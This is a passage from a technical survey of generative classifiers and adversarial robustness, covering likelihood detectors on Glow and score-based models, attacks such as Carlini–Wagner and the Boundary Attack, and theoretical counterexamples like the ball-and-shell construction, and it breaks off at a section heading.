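A model could make wrong labels stand out only by being far more confident than its accuracy justifies. Suppose the log-likelihood gap between classes were 1,000 nats for every image. A model with 84% accuracy would score the true class 1,000 nats below the predicted class on 16% of images. Its label term would average about 160 nats, some 70 times that of a model that ignores the label. Training therefore discourages the gaps a detector would need.

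Subtracting the image's overall level from its score doesn't help, because Bayes' rule gives

log p(x|y) − log p(x) = log p(y|x) − log p(y)

If the classes are equally common, only the class probability is left on the right-hand side. A detector using this score would reject uncertain predictions, which any classifier can do without modelling images. It would accept an attack that produces a confident wrong label.

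The result also weakens the argument that an image's likelihood has to fall near the boundary between two classes. As an image moves from "cat" towards "dog", its likelihood under "cat" only has to fall by 13.8 nats relative to its likelihood under "dog". Both likelihoods can rise by hundreds of nats if the image also becomes smoother on the way.

### Digits on photographic backgrounds

The log C argument applies to MNIST too. An MNIST image, padded to 1,024 pixels, takes about 970 bits to encode at 0.95 bits per dimension. The label accounts for at most 0.3% of those bits, yet Glow reached 96.9% accuracy without reweighting. The size of log C alone can't explain why digits were so much easier to classify than photographs.

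Fetaya and colleagues attribute the difference to how much uncertainty about the image remains once the class is known. The average of all the 3s in the training set predicts most pixels of a new 3 quite well. But knowing that a photograph shows a cat doesn't determine where the cat is, how it is sitting or what is behind it.

With ten classes, the label carries at most 3.32 bits of information about an image in either MNIST or CIFAR-10. How much it helps a simple model differs between the two datasets. *Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation* compares one Gaussian for all images with a separate Gaussian for each class. The separate Gaussians raised the average log-likelihood by 22 nats on MNIST but lowered it by 337 nats on CIFAR-10, probably because each one had only a tenth of the images to learn from.

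To test their explanation, Fetaya's group made a dataset that is as easy to classify as MNIST but about as hard to model as CIFAR-10. They replaced the black background of each digit with a random greyscale CIFAR-10 photograph. The pixels that identify the digit stayed the same, so any added difficulty came from details unrelated to the class.

They controlled the amount of detail by blurring the backgrounds with a Gaussian filter. A wide filter removes nearly all fine texture and leaves soft patches of grey, which makes the images more like plain MNIST. They then trained Glow on each version with the reweighted loss.

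| Images | Blur width | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MNIST | – | 99% | 1.10 |
| Digits on photographs | 5 | 99% | 1.67 |
| Digits on photographs | 1 | 99% | 3.30 |
| Digits on photographs | 0 | 98% | 4.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | – | 84% | 3.53 |

Removing the blur from the backgrounds almost tripled the bits per dimension, from 1.67 to 4.58, while accuracy fell by only one percentage point. The 4.58 bits per dimension is higher than the figure for CIFAR-10 itself, possibly because the three channels of a colour photograph are similar, so a model can predict much of one from another.

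The models also differed in how they scored blends of two images. On plain MNIST, a blend of two different digits had a much lower likelihood than either original, as one would hope. On MNIST digits with sharp photographic backgrounds, blends had higher likelihoods on average than real images, as on CIFAR-10. Yet the classifier was nearly as accurate with these backgrounds as on plain MNIST, so a generative classifier can be very accurate and still give high likelihoods to images that belong to no class.

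Another, simpler explanation for the blends is that averaging two unrelated photographs lowers the contrast, and the earlier experiments found that low-contrast images get higher likelihoods. If both photographs have the same mean and variance, a half-and-half blend has half the variance. On plain MNIST, blending instead produces half-grey strokes, which rarely occur in the training images.

All the models in the table used the reweighted loss, so their high accuracy doesn't show whether plain maximum likelihood would still learn the digits against a detailed background. Blends are also only an indirect test of robustness, because an attacker can make any small change to an image and isn't limited to moving it in a straight line towards another one.

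## Attacks that fool the classifier and its likelihood detector together

A generative classifier can add a likelihood detector with almost no extra computation, because it has already computed the likelihoods. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma saw an advantage in using the same model for both. They argued that a separately trained density model may rely on different features from the classifier, so it can miss an image that lies on the data manifold but exploits a weakness of the classifier. In a normalizing flow, though, the label and the detector's score depend on different parts of the same likelihood, and an attacker can change the label while barely changing the score.

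### Why the volume term cancels

In a flow with one latent Gaussian per class, the volume term is the same for every class. It therefore disappears when we subtract the log-likelihoods of an image x under two classes a and b, which leaves only how well the latent vector f(x) fits the two Gaussians:

log p(x|a) − log p(x|b) = log N(f(x); μ_a, Σ_a) − log N(f(x); μ_b, Σ_b)

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Normalizing Flows*, used this cancellation to build a classifier called FlowGMM. It gives every class a Gaussian with the same variance σ² in all directions, which simplifies the difference further:

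log p(x|a) − log p(x|b) = (‖f(x) − μ_b‖² − ‖f(x) − μ_a‖²) / 2σ²
= (μ_a − μ_b) · (f(x) − m) / σ²

Here m is the midpoint between the two centres. The classifier picks the class whose centre is nearest to f(x), and the last line shows that this is a linear rule applied to f(x). A discriminative network has the same structure, in which many layers compute features and a linear layer turns them into class scores. The exact likelihood does not make the decision more stable.

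Nor does training keep f(x) from changing quickly when x changes, because maximum likelihood rewards a large volume term.

A rough estimate shows how small a change could be enough. Izmailov and colleagues drew the class centres at random from a standard Gaussian and set σ to 1. In D dimensions, a typical image then has a squared latent distance of D from its own centre and 3D from any other. The gap in log-likelihood is (3D − D)/2 = D, or 3,072 nats for CIFAR-10, which looks very safe. The distance from f(x) to the boundary between the two classes is

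(3D − D) / (2√(2D)) = √(D/2) ≈ 39

Suppose the flow reaches 3.5 bits per dimension. With colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the log2-density is 8 − 3.5 = 4.5 bits per value. The Gaussian contributes about −2.05 bits, so the volume term must contribute 6.55. The network therefore stretches space by a factor of about 2^6.55, or 94, in a typical direction. If the direction between the two centres is that sensitive, an ℓ2 change of 39/94, or about 0.42, reaches the boundary. That is about 2 steps out of 255 in each colour value. This estimate treats the network as linear near the image, and a real attacker can look for a more sensitive path.

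The wide gap didn't make the classifier's confidence reliable. FlowGMM gave nearly every class a probability close to 0 or 1. It labelled 89.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but its label term averaged 2.98 nats, worse than the 2.30 of a model that ignores the label. Fitting σ on held-out images reduced the label term to 0.444 nats without changing which class was nearest.

### What the detector measures

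The detector uses the whole log-likelihood, including the volume term. Fetaya and colleagues set its threshold at 4.0 bits per dimension, and an average CIFAR-10 photograph scores 3.54 under their reweighted Glow. The photograph's log-likelihood can therefore fall by 0.46 × 3,072 bits, or about 980 nats, before the detector rejects it. Turning a 99.999% confident "cat" into an equally confident "dog" requires a change of only 27.6 nats, enough to reverse the 13.8-nat gap between the two classes' log-likelihoods.

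The detector also has no access to the true class. It uses p(x), which is summed over all classes. As an altered cat photograph becomes less likely under "cat" and more likely under "dog", the rise can make up for the fall.

Small changes to an image can move its overall likelihood a long way in either direction. In *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019) used projected gradient descent to make CIFAR-10 test images as unlikely as possible under Glow, with no classifier involved. The table gives the average bits per dimension for an ordinary Glow and for one they trained on an equal mix of clean and perturbed images.

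| Largest change per colour value | Ordinary Glow | Glow trained on the mix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 1 step | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| 2 steps | 14 | 5.0 |
| 4 steps | 320 | 5.3 |
| 8 steps | 2,000,000 | 5.9 |

Changing pixel values by one step out of 255, which is invisible, was enough to make ordinary photographs look like outliers. Pope and colleagues explained why for a simple Gaussian model. They showed that the most damaging direction for an image at the mean is the one in which the training data vary least. In photographs, that direction probably consists of small differences between neighbouring pixels.

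The attack can also be run in reverse, by changing each value in an image of random static by at most 8 steps to raise its likelihood. One such image reached 4.2 bits per dimension, close to the scores of real photographs, although it still looked like static. Mixed training made the likelihood of real images much more stable, but they still scored 5.9 bits per dimension after an attack of the same size, so a threshold near the clean average would reject them.

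These results help explain why likelihood detectors do well against attackers who ignore them. A perturbation designed only to change the label usually also disturbs neighbouring pixels, which sharply lowers the likelihood. The results also suggest that an attacker who considers the likelihood has many ways to restore it.

### Two attacks on Glow and its detector

Fetaya and colleagues tested this on the reweighted and split-prior versions of Glow described in the previous section, using two attacks that work very differently.

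The Carlini–Wagner attack follows gradients. As Carlini and Wagner (2017) describe it in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, it searches for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

The first term keeps the change small. The second, ℓ(x′), falls as the score of the wrong class rises above all the others, and stops falling once its lead reaches a chosen margin. The attack finds the constant c by trial. To attack the detector too, Fetaya's group added a penalty that is zero for accepted images:

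max(0, −log p(x′) − T)

where T is the detection threshold.

The Boundary Attack, which Schott's group also used against ABS, starts from an image that already has the wrong label and moves it towards the original in small steps, keeping only steps that leave the label wrong. To include the detector, the researchers added an eleventh label, "non-image", for everything the detector rejects. The attack usually starts from a random image, but the detector easily recognises static, so they started from a real image of the wrong class instead.

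An attack counted as successful if the ℓ2 change was at most 1.5 on MNIST or 33/255, about 0.13, on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 bound is so small that, spread evenly over the image, it changes each colour value by only about 0.6/255. The table gives the share of attacks that fooled the classifier without being rejected, first for the reweighted model and then for the split-prior model.

| Dataset | Attack | Attacker targets the classifier only | Attacker targets classifier and detector |
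|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 0%, 1% | 17%, 14% |
| MNIST | Boundary | 43%, 36% | 0%, 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 0%, 0% | 6%, 3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary | 67%, 72% | 100%, 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack got every altered image past both the classifier and the detector, even though the detector's threshold was strict enough to reject 21.4% of unaltered test photographs. Without trying to avoid detection, the attack still succeeded about 70% of the time.

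The defence's much better results against the Carlini–Wagner attack mostly reflect a weakness of the attack. It fooled the classifier in 97% to 100% of cases in nearly every test, so the classifier alone offered almost no protection. (The exception is the split-prior model on CIFAR-10, for which the paper reports 0% when only the classifier is the target and 100% in the joint attack. The 0% is probably a mistake.) But the attack usually failed to fool the detector at the same time. The Boundary Attack found images that fool both for every photograph tested, so the gradient search must have missed such images. A researcher who ran only the gradient-based attack would have concluded that the detector stops 94% or more of all attacks.

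Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious way to combine the classifier's loss with the detector's often makes a defence look much stronger than it is, because the two losses change on very different scales. In one of their tests, a detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images made with their first combined loss, and they had to design another loss to defeat it.

On MNIST, the Boundary Attack's success rate fell from 43% and 36% to zero when it targeted both the classifier and the detector instead of ignoring the detector. Undetected attacks still exist despite the 0%, since the simpler version found many within the same bound. An attacker could use whichever version works for each digit and would succeed at least 43% of the time against the reweighted model. Fetaya and colleagues describe their digit models as robust, but the digit classifier ABS kept 80% accuracy at this ℓ2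 bound without rejecting any images.

### Blends between two images

To find out why the Boundary Attack behaved so differently on the two datasets, Fetaya's group looked at the images it passes through. The attack moves roughly along the straight line between an image of the wrong class and the image under attack. They therefore took pairs of images x₀ and x₁ from different classes, all correctly labelled and accepted by the detector, and scored the blends

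x_α = α · x₁ + (1 − α) · x₀

for 100 values of α between 0 and 1.

Blends of two digits have much lower likelihoods than the originals. The detector accepted every blend between the two digits for only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. An attack that has to stay among accepted images can therefore almost never move in a straight line from one digit to another. The simpler version of the attack can cross the rejected region and sometimes reaches an accepted image on the other side, which explains its higher success rate.

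On CIFAR-10, blends are slightly more likely on average than real images. The detector accepted every blend of all 1,179 pairs, and the label changed smoothly from one class to the other. It is hard to call this detector a defence against unusual images, because a half-and-half mixture of a frog and a truck scores better than about a fifth of the real test photographs.

A typicality test, which also rejects unusually high likelihoods, would not help much here. The blends were only slightly more likely than the photographs, so most of them would fall between the test's two thresholds.

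The CIFAR-10 result also goes against the expectation that images near a class boundary should be unlikely. Izmailov and colleagues expected this of flows because the boundary lies halfway between the latent centres, where the Gaussians have low density. Their FlowGMM behaved this way on MNIST. Latent paths between different digits crossed a low-density region and produced badly formed digits, while paths between two examples of the same digit did not.

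With FlowGMM's random centres, moving f(x) 39.2 units to the boundary lowers the latent term by 39.2²/2, or about 768 nats, which is only 0.36 bits per dimension on a CIFAR-10 image. The detector described above would still accept an average photograph that lost 980 nats. The volume term can also rise along the way and cancel part of the loss. Something like this must have happened in Fetaya's models, since the overall likelihood of the blends didn't fall.

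### PixelDefend

Song and colleagues had used likelihoods against adversarial images in 2017, with a discriminative classifier and a separate PixelCNN. Their detector ranks a new image among the training images. If T of the N training images have a likelihood no higher than the new image's, its p-value is

p = (T + 1) / (N + 1)

With 50,000 training images, an image with a higher likelihood than only 499 of them has a p-value of 0.01. The p-values of unaltered test images should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and they nearly were. The p-values of perturbed images clustered near zero, though less strongly for attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the classifier.

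The test only flags images with low likelihoods. Song's group noticed that PixelCNN was "only sensitive in one direction", meaning it was easy to detect changes that lowered the likelihood, but not changes that raised it.

PixelDefend uses PixelCNN to repair images. It replaces one colour value at a time with the most probable value within 16 steps of the original, given the values it has already replaced. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. On CIFAR-10, this reduced accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%. It raised accuracy from 0% to 46% under the strongest of five attacks, which could change each value by up to 8 steps. Combining PixelDefend with a classifier trained on perturbed images gave about 70%.

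These attacks targeted the classifier without the repair step. Song and colleagues gave several reasons why an attack on the whole system would be difficult:

- Repairing an image takes thousands of steps in sequence. When they tried to differentiate through all of them, the gradients vanished and the attack returned the original images unchanged.
- The attack was slow, needing about 10 hours for 100 images.
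- Searching for likely images by gradient worked badly, and often ended at images less likely than the starting point.
- They trained the two networks separately, so a change that fools the classifier is unlikely to be one that also raises the likelihood.

The last argument is the reverse of Li, Bradshaw and Sharma's case for a shared model. Neither arrangement resisted attacks well. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) avoided the long chain of gradients by running PixelDefend normally for the prediction but replacing it with a simple differentiable approximation when computing the gradient. With changes of up to 8 steps per value, accuracy fell to 9%. Combining PixelDefend with adversarial training was no more robust than adversarial training alone.

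The images in the original test were therefore unchanged because the attack failed, not because the defence was strong. The new attack targeted the repair step and didn't try to pass the rank test, so its results don't show how many of the altered images the detector would have caught.

Athalye and colleagues also studied Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest one that a GAN can generate. On MNIST, they found images that the GAN could generate and that looked like the original digit, but that the classifier labelled wrongly. These images are direct evidence that adversarial images can lie on the manifold, at least the one that a model has learned. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would leave them unchanged. The real system finds the closest image only approximately, which disrupted these attacks, but a modified attack succeeded 45% of the time.

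### Other detectors under attack

Other kinds of detectors have failed this kind of test too. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined ten proposed detectors of adversarial images and found a way around all of them. They considered attackers who don't know the detector exists, attackers who know everything about it, and attackers who know its design but not its parameters.

One of the ten detectors was close to a class-conditional likelihood detector. It estimates the density of features from a classifier's last hidden layer, using the training images of the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, it failed even against attackers who didn't know about it. For 80% of test images, the nearest adversarial image had a higher density than the original, so no threshold could separate the two groups by flagging low-density images as adversarial.

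The same detector did catch adversarial digits on MNIST. To defeat it, Carlini and Wagner first found an image that fooled the classifier, then adjusted it with a penalty for low density. They aimed for the median density of the training images, so the detector scored a successful image as more typical than half of the training data. The attack succeeded, but it raised the average ℓ2 change from 2.05 to 3.81, large enough for people to begin to notice.

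Detection results on MNIST digits can be misleading. One proposed detector looked for unusual values in the directions along which images normally vary least. It worked on MNIST because the pixels at the edge of an MNIST image are nearly always black, and the attacks had made them slightly grey. An attacker could evade it by leaving the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the researchers found no difference between clean and adversarial images. A general statistical test for differences between two sets of images also failed on CIFAR-10, even when it could compare 10,000 images at once.

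Newer work on both approaches includes *FlowPure* (2025), which repairs adversarial images with continuous normalizing flows, and *USAD* (2026), which proposes a new statistical detector. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) tested related detectors, which decide whether a diffusion model generated an image by checking how well such a model can reconstruct it. The attacker knew both the detector and the diffusion model and differentiated through the reconstruction and the detector together. The detectors did well on unaltered images but were highly vulnerable to this attack. They don't apply a threshold to a likelihood, so the result is only indirect evidence about likelihood detectors. It does weaken one argument for PixelDefend, because a long generative process before the final decision no longer keeps an attacker from computing useful gradients.

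## A nearly perfect model with undetectable errors

The flows in the previous section modeled photographs imperfectly, but a much better density model can also be vulnerable to the same attacks. Fetaya and colleagues constructed an example in which the model is almost indistinguishable from the true distribution. Yet for nearly half of all inputs, an attacker can make a small change that produces a confident wrong label and a higher likelihood.

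### The ball and the shells

The example has two equally common classes of points in d-dimensional space. Let U(a, b) be the uniform distribution over all points whose distance from the origin is between a and b, so that U(0, 1) fills a solid ball of radius 1. The true class densities are

p(x|0) = λ₁ U(0, 1) + (1 − λ₁) U(1, 1 + Δ)
p(x|1) = λ₂ U(0, 1) + (1 − λ₂) U(2, 3)

Both λ₁ and λ₂ are tiny, so nearly all of class 0 lies in a thin shell of width Δ around the ball, and nearly all of class 1 lies in a thick shell much farther out. A few points of each class fall inside the ball, but λ₁ is much larger than λ₂, so class 0 is almost always the correct label there.

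The model q has class 1 exactly right and differs from the truth only in class 0, which it spreads evenly over the ball and the thin shell:

q(x|0) = U(0, 1 + Δ)
q(x|1) = p(x|1)

Volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so the ball and thin shell together have V = (1 + Δ)^d times the volume of the ball alone. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class 0 at any point in the ball is

λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂) under the data, and 1 / (1 + λ₂V) under the model.

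This example uses d = 200, Δ = 0.1, λ₁ = 0.0001 and λ₂ = 0.00000101, so V is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million. The table gives each density as a multiple of the model's density for class 0.

| Region | Class 0, data | Class 0, model | Class 1, data and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 19,000 | 1 | 192 |
| Thin shell | 0.9999 | 1 | 0 |
| Outer shell | 0 | 0 | less than 10^−87 |

In the ball, the true probability of class 0 is 19,000 out of 19,192, or 99%. The model gives class 0 a probability of 1 out of 193, or 0.5%, so it assigns 99.5% to the wrong class.

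An attacker only needs to move a point in the thin shell straight towards the centre until it enters the ball. The point moves at most 0.1, while two random points in the shell are about 1.55 apart. The true class is still 0, but the model now returns class 1. The model's density, summed over both classes, is 193 times higher in the ball than in the shell, so the attack raises the log-likelihood by about 5.3 nats. Because the ball has the highest density anywhere, a detector that rejects low likelihoods would have to reject everything outside the ball before it rejected the attacked point.

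Almost exactly half the data lies in the thin shell, and the attack works on all of it. Ordinary testing would hardly reveal the problem, because the model mislabels only about one point in 20,000. A test set of 10,000 points would contain no point from the ball about 60% of the time.

### How small the divergences are

Maximum likelihood minimises KL(data ‖ model). Class 1 contributes nothing, because the model has it exactly right, and class 0 counts for half:

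KL(data ‖ model) = ½ [λ₁ ln(λ₁V) + (1 − λ₁) ln((1 − λ₁)V / (V − 1))]
≈ ½ [0.000985 − 0.000100] ≈ 0.00044 nats

The reverse divergence, KL(model ‖ data), is about 0.00005 nats. "Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models" (Fetaya et al.) leaves out the factor of one half and uses a simpler upper bound, λ₁ d ln(1 + Δ), which is 0.0019 here. With either calculation, both divergences are below 0.002 nats.

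No image model comes close to this. The PixelCNN++ that Salimans and colleagues trained with labels needed about 61 bits more per CIFAR-10 image than the one they trained without labels. The divergence of the model trained with labels from the true distribution must therefore be at least about 42 nats, nearly 100,000 times that of the model in the example.

The general result of Fetaya's group, their Proposition 1, is that for any ε, δ and Δ there is a data distribution and a model, in a high enough dimension, for which both divergences are below ε. Nevertheless, with probability above 1/3, a random input has an altered version within distance Δ such that:

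- the model labels the original correctly, with a probability of at least 1 − δ;
- the true class of the altered input is the same;
- the model gives the altered input a wrong label, again with a probability of at least 1 − δ;
- the model's density at the altered input is at least as high as its median density.

Two further conditions exclude trivial examples. Any ball of radius Δ can be made to contain as small a fraction of the data as desired, so Δ is a small change. The distribution also can't be pathological, such as one where the model errs only at points with rational coordinates.

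### Why it takes many dimensions

For the proof to work, λ₁ has to be large enough that the model can be confidently wrong inside the ball and small enough to keep the divergence below ε. Fetaya and colleagues set λ₂ = λ₁δ/(1 − δ) and arrive at

((1 − δ)/δ)² / (1 + Δ)^d < λ₁ < ε / (d ln(1 + Δ))

The table shows these limits for δ = 0.01, ε = 0.002 and Δ = 0.1.

| Dimension | V | λ₁ must be above | λ₁ must be below |
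|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14,000 | 0.71 | 0.00021 |
| 150 | 1.6 million | 0.0061 | 0.00014 |
| 200 | 190 million | 0.000052 | 0.000105 |
| 300 | 2.6 trillion | 0.000000004 | 0.000070 |

At 100 or 150 dimensions, no λ₁ satisfies both conditions. At 200, the value of 0.0001 used above just satisfies them. The lower limit shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows, while the upper limit shrinks only in inverse proportion to it, so a suitable λ₁ exists once the dimension is high enough. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a shell only 0.6% as wide as the ball's radius would be enough.

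The exponential comes from the ratio of the two balls' volumes. In two dimensions, a disc of radius 1 fills 83% of a disc of radius 1.1. In 200 dimensions, the smaller ball fills less than one part in 100 million of the larger one. A model that spreads class 0 evenly over the larger ball therefore puts almost none of it in the smaller one, and underestimates the density there by a factor of 19,000. But this error enters the divergence as the logarithm of that factor, 9.85, multiplied by the share of class 0 in the smaller ball, one in 10,000.

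Almost everything in class 0 lies within Δ of this badly modelled region. Confident mistakes with a high density must be rare, because a high density over a large volume would use up too much probability. But an attacker can reach a mistake from any input within Δ of it, and in high dimensions the set of points within Δ of a small region can be enormously larger than the region.

### Detectors that also reject high densities

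The word "undetectable" needs some qualification, because in the example a detector that rejects unusually high densities as well as low ones could catch every attack by rejecting the whole ball. It would also reject one real point in 20,000.

A small change to the example defeats this detector too. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that a continuous, invertible change of coordinates can give every point any density we choose. We can stretch the ball outwards by 2.7%, which multiplies its volume by 193, and push the thin shell into the space between radius 1.027 and 1.1 without changing its volume. The model's total density is then the same in the ball as in the shell, so no test based on that density can tell them apart. The attack also becomes slightly shorter. The class probabilities and both divergences don't change, because the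 same invertible map applies to the data and the model.

Le Lan and Dinh draw a stronger conclusion about detectors in general. Even a model with zero divergence can't guarantee that low-density inputs are anomalous, because describing the same inputs in different coordinates could reverse their density ranking. A classifier built from a model with zero divergence would be as accurate as possible, but the counterexample shows that nearly zero divergence is not enough to make it robust.

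### The adversarial spheres

The example builds on one from Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, better known as *Adversarial Spheres*. Their data lie on two concentric spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the task is to say which sphere a point is on. They trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions and found no errors on 20 million test points. They then attacked it by gradient descent, returning to the same sphere after every step so that each altered point was as probable as the original and had the same true label. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

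Gilmer's group proved that any classifier with some errors has this problem on the spheres. If it labels a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the dimension and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a Gaussian lies. With 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, this is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Raising accuracy to 99.9999% only doubles it. The errors are farthest from other points when they form a single cap around a pole, but nearly all the area of a high-dimensional sphere is close to its equator, so even a cap with 1% of the area reaches almost that far.

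They concluded that there is "no hope of finding some identifying characteristic" of an adversarial example. Fetaya and colleagues object that this doesn't follow for a generative classifier, because the model may assign the altered point a different density even though its true density is unchanged. A model can mislabel a point because the likelihood under the right class falls sharply while the likelihood under the wrong class barely changes. The total likelihood then falls, and a detector can reject the point. In the ball-and-shell example, however, the likelihood under class 0 stays the same during the attack while the likelihood under class 1 rises from zero to 192 times the class 0 value, so the total can only rise.

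Maximum likelihood minimises KL(data ‖ model), which can stay small on the spheres even when the model gives a point on one sphere some density under the other class. KL(model ‖ data) is infinite for such a model, because the two classes never overlap and the divergence divides by a true density of zero. Fetaya et al. swap the two, calling KL(data ‖ model) infinite and saying that maximum likelihood minimises KL(model ‖ data). Their own example avoids the issue, because both classes are present in the ball and both divergences are finite.

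### A bound for every classifier

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, also derive vulnerability from high-dimensional geometry, but they assume that a smooth generator produces the images from Gaussian codes. Suppose that moving the code by a distance of 1 changes the image by at most L, and that no class covers more than half of the images. Then, for any classifier, the share of images that a change of size η or less can push into another class is at least

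1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η² / 2L²)

For η = 2L this is 83%. A typical code has length √d, where d is now the number of values in the code. If the images are scaled to the same typical length, a change of 2L is small relative to an image whenever L is much smaller than √d. A similar bound on the average distance holds if the generator is only approximately right.

This bound applies to every way of dividing the images into classes, including the correct one. The classes themselves therefore lie close together, so small changes would also alter the true label and fool people. In Fetaya's example, small changes leave the true label the same, and a robust classifier is easy to find. The rule "class 0 if the distance from the origin is below 1.5" is wrong on about one point in two million, and no change of 0.1 affects its answer. The vulnerability in Fetaya's example comes from the model's small error,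 while on Gilmer's spheres and under Fawzi's assumptions it comes from the data.

### Whether natural images have this geometry

The counterexample proves that a small KL divergence, in either direction or both, does not by itself guarantee robustness or detection. A guarantee requires a more specific assumption about the model, such as the explicit formula that later work used to study a theoretically optimal diffusion classifier. The example doesn't show that photographs have a dense, rarely visited region next to most images of a class. Fetaya's group also chose the model by hand, so the example doesn't show that training would produce this particular error.

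Measurements on real images are mostly evidence against the stronger claim that geometry makes every classifier fragile. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues found a region that contains 1% of the digits but is on average 6.59 away from a random digit. For an ordinary network with a similar error rate, the nearest errors were only 1.3 away. The geometry of digits would therefore allow much more robustness than that network achieved.

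Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched CIFAR-10 in the same way and found a region that contains 5.2% of the test images. Adding every image within 8/255 of the region raises that share to only 6.3%. A classifier that made errors only in that region would have a robust accuracy of about 93.7%, though nobody knows whether a network could learn such a classifier.

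Fawzi's bound is similarly loose in practice. For CIFAR-10, it implies that a change of 10% of the image's length can fool any classifier on a quarter of the images. In practice, a change of 0.2% was enough to fool an adversarially trained network, and 0.02% was enough for an ordinary one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, extended the bound to generators with a separate function for each class. On ten classes of generated ImageNet-style pictures, their bound allowed 81.8% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 2, while the best trained classifier reached 49.1%. They estimated the generator's smoothness by sampling, which tends to make the bound too low, so the real gap may be larger.

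There is also a theoretical reason to expect that robust classifiers exist for natural images. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proves that a robust classifier exists if each class occupies its own small region and the regions are far enough apart. The ball-and-shell data satisfy this condition except for the few points in the ball. People recognise objects reliably despite small perturbations, which suggests that natural images satisfy a similar condition.

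None of these measurements tests a particular generative model for the kind of error in the counterexample. We can't check the model's divergence from the true distribution either because, as *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) points out, that would require the true distribution's entropy, which nobody knows for natural images.

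## A score-based classifier with better likelihood and no adversarial robustness

The ball-and-shell example proves that a nearly perfect density model can be fragile, but Fetaya's group built it by hand. On real photographs, the attacks on Glow might have worked only because Glow was a mediocre classifier and image model. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in 2021 with a score-based model of CIFAR-10. Their classifier was nearly as accurate as a discriminative network and had a good likelihood, yet it mislabelled every image they attacked.

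### Computing a likelihood with a differential equation

A score-based model starts from a process that gradually mixes noise into an image until, at time T, only Gaussian noise is left. A network learns the score at every time t, which is the direction in which a small change to the noisy image raises its log-density fastest. With the score, the random process can be replaced by an ordinary differential equation, which moves each image to its noise vector along a fixed, smooth path:

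dx/dt = F(x, t, y) = f(x, t) − ½ g(t)² s(x, t, y)

The functions f and g are fixed in advance and set how fast the process shrinks the image and how fast it adds noise. The network supplies the score s, which depends on the class label y. The equation works like a normalizing flow with infinitely many thin layers, so it has an exact log-likelihood with the same two parts as Glow's:

log p(x|y) = log p_T(x(T)) + ∫₀ᵀ ∇·F(x(t), t, y) dt

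Here p_T is the Gaussian at the end of the path. The divergence ∇·F is the rate at which the equation stretches the space around the image, so the integral is the volume term. To classify an image, Zimmermann's group does the following for each of the ten labels:

1. Add a little uniform noise to the pixel values, which removes the problem of density spikes on whole numbers.
2. Solve the equation from time 0 to T with that label as an input to the network, and sum the divergence along the way.
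3. Add the log-density of the end point x(T) under the Gaussian.

The classifier returns the label with the highest total. In an invented one-pixel example, suppose the equation doubles all distances under label A and quadruples them under label B. A pixel 0.5 from the mean then ends at a distance of 1 under A and 2 under B.

| Label | End point | Log-density of the end point | Volume term | Log-likelihood |
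|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1.419 | ln 2 = 0.693 | −0.726 |
| B | 2 | −2.919 | ln 4 = 1.386 | −1.533 |

The log-likelihood is 0.807 nats higher under label A, which gives that label a probability of 69% if the two classes are equally common. The volume terms differ between the labels because the label changes the equation, so they don't cancel as they did in the class-conditional flows. That cancellation therefore can't explain why the score-based classifier fails.

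The formula is exact, but the computed values are approximate. The divergence is a sum of 3,072 derivatives for a CIFAR-10 image, so Zimmermann's group estimated it with random vectors, averaging 30 estimates, or 10 in the robustness tests. Accuracy had almost levelled off at 10 estimates.

### High accuracy and good likelihood together

Zimmermann and his co-authors first considered training one model per class, as in ABS, but each model would have seen only a tenth of the images, which led to unstable training and heavy overfitting. Instead, they trained a single network of 67 million parameters and fed it the label in the same way as the time t. They used plain maximum likelihood, without the extra weight on the label that the flows had needed.

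| Classifier | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Glow with split prior | 84.0% | 3.53 |
| Reweighted flow of Ardizzone and colleagues | 89.7% | 5.25 |
| Score-based classifier | 95.04% | 3.11 |
| WideResNet-28-12, discriminative | 95.42% | – |

This ended the earlier trade-off between accuracy and likelihood. The network learned to use the label even though the incentive to do so was as weak as before. A deeper version improved the likelihood to 3.08 bits at the same accuracy.

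The score-based model's likelihood was good but not the best available. PixelCNN++ had reached 2.92 bits per dimension in 2017, and the best model that Zimmermann's group cites, an unconditional diffusion model from 2021, reached 2.49. The score-based model was 0.62 bits per dimension worse than the diffusion model, or about 1,900 bits per image, so it was still far from the true distribution of photographs.

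### The attack and its cost

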